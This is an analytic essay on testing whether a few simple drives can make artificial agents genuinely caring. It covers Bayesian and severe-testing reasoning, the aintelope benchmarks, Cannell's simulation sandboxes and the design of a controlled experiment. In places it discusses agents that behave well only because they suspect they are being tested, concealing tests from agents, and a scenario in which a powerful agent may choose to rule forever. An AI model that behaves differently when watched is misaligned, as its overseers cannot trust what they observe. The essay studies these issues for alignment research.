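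This reply is sound but limited, because it depends entirely on identification, the least supported of the hypothesis's four claims. It also answers the third premise only if engineers can build an AI whose mind is similar enough for the copied mechanism to work. As for the fourth premise, an AI that already valued altruism, and approved of valuing it, would presumably try to avoid changes it expected to remove its altruism. The danger would be greatest earlier, when the AI had acquired some kindness but did not yet regard it as worth keeping.

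The third reply is that a mechanism with an accidental origin can still be simple. Much of the genetic code, for example, may be a historical accident, yet it fits in a table with 64 entries. Soares's list of details does not show that kindness is complex either, because a few settings for traits such as patience and forgiveness would still describe it compactly.

The conditions that produce care could be simple to describe but unlikely to arise by chance. Suppose producing care requires one particular combination of 20 yes-or-no settings. Anyone who knows the combination can write it down in 20 characters, but a process that picks settings at random will find it about once in a million tries. Soares's argument would then be a sound warning against hoping that social training alone will produce kindness, but it would do little to weaken the hypothesis that a few known drives could produce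 it.

### Can a gridworld serve as a model organism?

Someone who works with small models might answer the worries about scale by pointing out that geneticists learned a great deal about human genes from fruit flies, despite how different flies are from people. Simplification is legitimate when the factors left out do not affect the mechanism under study.

That principle is sound, but biologists usually have a reason to think it applies. Flies and humans inherited many of the same genes from a common ancestor, and researchers can check whether a particular gene does the same job in both. Engineers who test small models of aircraft in wind tunnels have a different reason, because they know from the theory of fluids which quantities to keep the same when they change the size. A gridworld agent shares no ancestry with humans, and we have no theory of what to keep the same when we shrink a social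 world. Any resemblance between its mechanism and ours comes from what the designers chose to put in.

The defence works for narrow claims. Language, culture and a human body are probably irrelevant to whether a learner rewarded for a partner's wellbeing will learn to improve it, and a five-cell world is adequate for testing that. The defence also has some force for the imprinting and curiosity experiments, because researchers checked the artificial animals against real ones.

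The evidence is much weaker for care. Small changes have reversed the results of several experiments. Giving agents a record of their own last action turned failure into success in the task with the hidden key, and adding a fifth member to a group of four ruined a shared harvest. If one extra input or player can matter that much, we have little reason to assume that leaving out years of family life makes no difference.

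Some of the omitted factors are also part of what "care" means. We call someone caring partly because they keep helping when it would be easier to look away, lie, or use their power over the other person. We can study a gene unrelated to breathing in flies even though they have no lungs. But a world without the temptation to ignore, deceive or exploit others leaves out the situations in which caring agents would behave differently from merely cooperative ones.

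## How much a result should change belief, and what a better test would be

Cooperation among simulated agents supports the compact value generator hypothesis only if cooperation is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of a result if the hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false. When the ratio is 1, the result should not change belief in the hypothesis.

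### Easy tests and hard tests

The calculation is simplest with odds:

odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose someone gives the hypothesis a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1. If the agents in an experiment would cooperate with probability 0.95 if the hypothesis were true and 0.90 if it were false, seeing them cooperate multiplies those odds by about 1.06 and raises belief to about 51%. Now suppose that agents would pass a harder test with probability 0.40 if the hypothesis were true and 0.05 if it were false. A pass multiplies the original odds by 8 and raises belief to about 89%. These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

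| Result | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the easy test | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fails the easy test | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Passes the hard test | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 89% |
| Fails the hard test | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 39% |

Failing the easy test changes belief much more than passing it does, so researchers who publish only their successes leave out the more informative results. They also have an incentive to choose easy tests, because if they give the hypothesis a 50% chance of being true, they should expect a positive result 92.5% of the time from the easy test and only 22.5% of the time from the hard one.

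Agents would have to pass the easy test 39 times in a row to provide as much evidence as one pass on the hard test, and that assumes the experiments are independent. Many cooperation experiments aren't, because their designers all put other agents' welfare into the reward. If one of these results can be explained without assuming that the agents care about each other, the same explanation probably applies to the rest.

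The ratio also depends on which claim we are testing. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing worlds, Possessors with coupled drives would have learned to feed their Partners whether or not human kindness comes from a few drives, so the ratio for the claim that it does is very close to 1. The same study is better evidence about whether noticing another's need is enough to make an agent help.

People will disagree about numbers like 0.90, but to defend one they have to say how often agents without anything like care would behave the same way, which is the right thing to argue about.

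### Severe tests and auxiliary assumptions

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has a related idea called severe testing. A claim passes a severe test if the result fits the claim and the test would very probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. In the example, the hard test exposes a false hypothesis 95% of the time and the easy test only 10% of the time. Mayo asks how good the whole procedure was at finding errors. She does not assign probabilities to hypotheses, so she would not raise this one's from 50% to 89%.

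The whole procedure includes everything the researchers tried before the result they report. Suppose they try 60 candidate drives one at a time on the hard test, and each has a 5% chance of passing for some reason other than care. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one drive passes is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If one of the 60 is the right drive and passes with probability 0.40, the chance of at least one pass rises only to about 97%. Reporting only the best drive therefore makes the hard test easy to pass, and a success should leave belief at about 50%.

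Failing the hard test lowers belief only to about 39%, because the test relies on auxiliary assumptions as well as the hypothesis, and a failure does not show which of them is wrong. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem made this point about physics more than a century ago. Here the assumptions might be that the learner is capable enough (say, with probability 0.7), that its world is rich enough (0.7) and that the researchers chose the right drives (0.8). Multiplying these gives a 0.39 chance that all three hold, close to the 0.40 in the example, so the agents would fail about six times in ten even if the hypothesis were true.

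Researchers can make a failure more informative by checking some of these assumptions separately. If they already knew that the learner and the world were good enough, a true hypothesis would have a 0.80 probability of passing. Failure would then lower belief in the hypothesis to about 17%, and success would raise it to about 94%.

One such check is whether the same learner can recognise individuals, predict where they are going and connect a reward with something it did much earlier. The simple learners in Malenfant and Richards's hidden-key task could not at first do the last of these. Researchers should also agree beforehand on what counts as capable enough. Otherwise, supporters of the hypothesis can explain away any failure by saying the learner wasn't capable enough.

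### The aintelope project

In June 2022, three people from the effective altruism community in Hamburg started a project called aintelope to test Byrnes's ideas in simulation. By August they had a toy world and a simple learning agent. They wanted to show that a relatively simple set of instincts can shape complex behaviour in a single agent, and then prosocial behaviour in groups. They also planned to compare these agents with others that had no instincts, to find out whether instincts make training faster.

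By then they had also collected more than 60 candidate instincts from neuroscience and other sources. The final list could still be short, but having so many candidates makes the selection problem much worse. There are 34,220 ways to choose three instincts from 60. If 5% of these combinations produced sharing for reasons unrelated to care, more than 1,700 would look like successes.

The project's later publications are mostly about tools and benchmarks. An early 2024 status report by aintelope describes hackathons, work on agents with several instincts, and a policy on publishing potentially dangerous information, but gives no result on prosocial behaviour. Volunteers did all the work until September 2023, when two members received funding from the Foresight Institute. That October, *The Firemaker* (Pihlakas, 2023) extended DeepMind's gridworld software to handle several agents, with an example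 scenario about the side effects of companies on the rest of the world.

The most substantial publication, *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024), describes a set of benchmarks partly funded through aintelope's non-profit company. The benchmarks are small worlds where agents must keep their food and water within limits, avoid using up resources and share. In the sharing task, two agents depend on a single food tile that never runs out, but only one can eat at a time. An agent gets cooperation points whenever it lets the other eat. A high score would be little evidence on whether instincts can grow into care, because the designer scores sharing directly.

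The results show how an auxiliary assumption can fail. The table compares two standard learning algorithms, DQN and A2C, with random actions and hand-written rules. The ranges in the table cover different network designs.

| Agent | Collecting food alone, changing layout | Sharing, changing layout | Sharing, fixed layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.9 | −87 | −88 |
| A2C | 0.5 to 0.6 | −89 | −93 |
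| DQN | 19.9 | −87 to −82 | −38 to −6 |
| Hand-written rules | 19.9 | 41.5 | 48.5 |

A2C did no better than chance at collecting food by itself when the layout kept changing, so its failure to share is not evidence about social motives. DQN collected food about as well as the hand-written rules did, but it was hardly better than random at sharing. It shared far better when the layout stayed the same, although the reward had not changed. An experimenter who tested DQN only with changing layouts might have concluded that the reward was at fault, when DQN had failed to generalise.

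GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, scored 11.35 on sharing with a changing layout, above every agent that learned from scratch. It had only one trial, and it had already learned from human text.

In the interview *Humans of AI Safety with Gunnar Zarncke*, founder Gunnar Zarncke describes the project's approach as reverse engineering brain-like behaviour. Pihlakas has since moved towards language models. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) reports that these models fail on similar benchmarks in ways that resemble runaway optimisation, where a system keeps maximising something long after more of it has stopped being useful. The project's original question about a few instincts and prosocial behaviour remains open.

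### Cannell's simulation sandboxes

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Cannell proposes a much more ambitious plan to raise artificial agents in simulated societies and test whether they become altruistic as they gain intelligence and power. "Simbox" is short for simulation sandbox, and LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". The simplest version would be a text adventure run by a language model. Later versions might resemble Minecraft and eventually a complete fantasy world, with magic in place of technology.

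His main reason is that engineers already test dangerous things in simulation, including nuclear weapons and cars, and a powerful AI could be more dangerous than either. He also argues that AI has advanced because researchers competed on shared benchmarks, and he expects a good benchmark for altruism to have a similar effect. If developers already train many experimental versions of a system, he thinks this approach might add as little as one final training run outside the sandbox.

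Cannell's agents would start out selfish. They would first seek empowerment and learn to model the agents around them, then gradually come to value what those agents value. He therefore expects altruism scores to fluctuate during development, much as a selfish child may grow into a generous adult. This is a good reason to test agents repeatedly and give the most weight to later tests.

In the last and most demanding test, one agent has won great power and must either give up its own life to bring all the others back, or leave them dead and rule forever. A selfish agent would have no reason to revive the others, since nobody could reward or punish it afterwards. Panels of human judges with access to the agents' thoughts would score this choice and earlier ones. Cannell also suggests copying the losing agents out of several simulations and asking them which winner's world they would prefer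 to live in.

#### Would the agents know?

An agent that suspects it is being tested has a selfish reason to behave well. Cannell would therefore raise agents in low-technology worlds, where they have no concept of a computer, and never let the judges' scores reach them. He worries more about religion, because agents who believe that a god will reward kindness after death may be kind for the reward. The designers would need to create cultures without that belief.

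Byrnes objects in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* that hiding the simulation makes it less like reality, so the same training might produce an altruistic agent in a world without computers and a dangerous one in ours. Cannell replies that people born in the year 2000 are about as altruistic as people born two thousand years earlier, and that a useful mechanism should be at least as robust. That is a reasonable point about humans, but the tests still need to establish whether an artificial agent's altruism is equally robust.

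Byrnes still considers simbox testing an excellent idea as an extra layer of protection. He thinks it works best when researchers already have a theory of why their agents should be safe and how they might fail, because they then know which failures to look for.

His objection matters less for the compact value generator hypothesis than for safety engineering. To find out whether a few drives can grow into care, researchers need agents that develop care in some environment, but they don't have to release those agents into the real world.

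#### No humans and not enough computing power

Critics also point out that agents in a world without humans would never learn to care about humans. Cannell answers that the goal is a general ability to learn what any other agent values. But an agent must first recognise which things count as agents. Simple animatronic robots often give people a strong impression of agency, and an AI that devoted itself to empowering such robots would be making a mistake.

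If agents came to care for each other in a test without people or human culture, the care could not have come from humans. But if Cannell is right that most human values are cultural, the agents' values might be kind without being very humanlike.

Computing power may be the most serious constraint. A simulated village might expose many kinds of psychopathy, but researchers would need a larger society to see how agents treat outsiders. Cannell estimates that early human-level AI would need 100 to 1,000 high-end graphics chips. He thinks a cluster of 1,000 could run 100 to 1,000 agents at once, but only if the agents shared most of their skills, concepts and memories. This would make any altruism harder to interpret, because each agent would mostly be helping near-copies of itself. Finding the right drives by trial and error would also mean raising many societies from the beginning, whereas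 evolution may have had half a billion years to search.

Cannell suggests a shortcut for the symbol grounding problem, which is to raise some agents, find the circuits that represent what others want, and build those circuits into the next generation. This might be sensible engineering, but it would weaken the case that a few simple drives are enough. A copied circuit with a million connections adds a million numbers to what the new agents have at birth, even if the reward that uses it fits on one line.

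### A discriminating experiment

A smaller experiment could still distinguish the hypothesis from its main alternatives. The table divides the 0.90 from the easy test among simpler explanations for cooperation and lists what would rule out each one. The shares are again illustrative.

| Simpler explanation | Share of the 0.90 | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| The designers put others' welfare into the reward | 0.30 | No direct access to others' states; comparison with team reward |
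| The agents expect something in return | 0.20 | Selfish agents that can reciprocate; helpless and unobserved partners |
| The researchers tried many drives and reported the best | 0.10 | Drives fixed in advance |
| Extra reward made the task easier to learn | 0.10 | A scrambled signal |
| The agents learned about kindness from human writing | 0.10 | No human text in training |
| The agents have a fixed habit of helping | 0.05 | Unfamiliar partners with new needs |
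| Something else | 0.05 | Nothing in this design |

If every control worked perfectly, only the last 0.05 would remain, as in the hard test.

#### Drives and world

In a better test, researchers would publish the drives before training and count everything needed to specify them, including the detectors that trigger them and any parts copied from a trained network. They should also write the shortest program they can that makes an agent help in all the planned tests. If the drives take more code than that program, the experiment may still show that drives can produce helping, but it doesn't support the claim that the drives are simple.

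In a better test, agents would see and hear each other but have no access to anyone else's hunger, pain or reward. Their bodies and expressions should vary, so that an agent cannot rely on every partner showing hunger the way it does. The test should also include a version with an untrained decoder, because Yoshida and Man found that an agent with one could keep its partner alive without having learned what the partner's expressions meant.

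A better test would need a world where agents have several needs, such as food, warmth and rest, and can deceive, harm or ignore others as well as help them. Young agents would also need adults to grow up with. If scripted adults punish selfish children, the children may learn to share just to avoid punishment, so every comparison group should grow up with the same adults.

Training the agents without human text avoids the pretraining confound in the agents themselves, but they could still learn human norms if a language model plays the adults or invents the society's customs. In that case, the researchers would need to show that agents without the social drives don't learn the same kindness from the same adults.

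#### Comparison groups

The team-reward agents would get feedback as immediate as that from the drives. If they still cannot learn to help, the world is probably too difficult, and a failure to help should not count against the drives. If they behave just like the agents with drives on every test, including the tests for favouritism below, the drives may amount to little more than a coupling weight.

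The selfish agents would have no social drives, but they could remember individuals, return favours and keep track of reputations. They would need the same learning algorithm and as much practice as the other agents. Selfish agents without memory would be too weak a baseline, because they could not discover that cooperation benefits them.

In the scrambled-signal group, the social drives would respond to recordings of a different agent from a different time. The drives would produce about as much reward, with similar ups and downs, but the reward would no longer depend on the agent's current partner. If the agent still helps, its helping does not depend on the partner's condition. In Sanyal's simpler system, helping did not persist when the signal was scrambled.

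#### Partners that separate the motives

The agents would then meet new partners and continue learning. Some partners would be unable to return a favour, and others would have unfamiliar bodies and needs. In some trials, nobody, including the partner, could find out who had helped. A final test would let agents mute a partner's cries without relieving its need.

| Motive | Partner cannot repay | New body and new need | Nobody can tell who helped | Agent can mute the cries |
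|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care for the partner | Helps | Looks for a way to help | Helps | Usually helps |
| Expected repayment | Stops | Helps if repayment is likely | Stops | Helps if repayment is likely |
| Habit | Keeps helping | Repeats the old action | Keeps helping | Keeps helping |
| Relief from the noise | Helps | Helps if the cries sound familiar | Helps | Mutes the cries |

Only care predicts the whole first row. The last column needs some tolerance because people sometimes look away from a friend's suffering too, so the researchers should say beforehand how often an agent may mute the cries and still pass.

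#### Predicting the faults as well

Humans also favour their own group, envy others and take revenge, and an experiment that measured only kindness would not test these parts of the hypothesis. If the drives include Byrnes's friend-or-enemy setting, the researchers could predict that agents will help a helpless member of their own group more readily than a helpless outsider, and will sometimes give up food to deprive a rival. Both tendencies should weaken if two groups later become allies.

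This pattern would be strong evidence because the simpler explanations don't predict it. Team reward gives an agent no reason to favour one group over another, and expected repayment gives it no reason to favour a partner that can never repay. A preference for familiar company would not be enough, since curiosity alone led the artificial fish to prefer the colour they grew up with. Researchers can test for these faults without wanting them in a finished AI system.

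#### How many runs

Training can give different results with different random seeds. Pihlakas reports cases where DQN agents did notably well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%. With 20 training runs, researchers would have about a 36% chance of missing a failure that occurs in 5% of runs. They would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Each run should train a new agent from a new seed, because testing one trained agent 59 times would not show how often training goes wrong.

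A full version would be expensive, but researchers could begin with Yoshida and Man's two-dimensional field, where both agents can already move, collect food and pass it on. They could give the agents different expressions, add a second need, and include a partner that can never return help. If a drive failed there while team reward succeeded, it would be a poor candidate for testing in a larger world.
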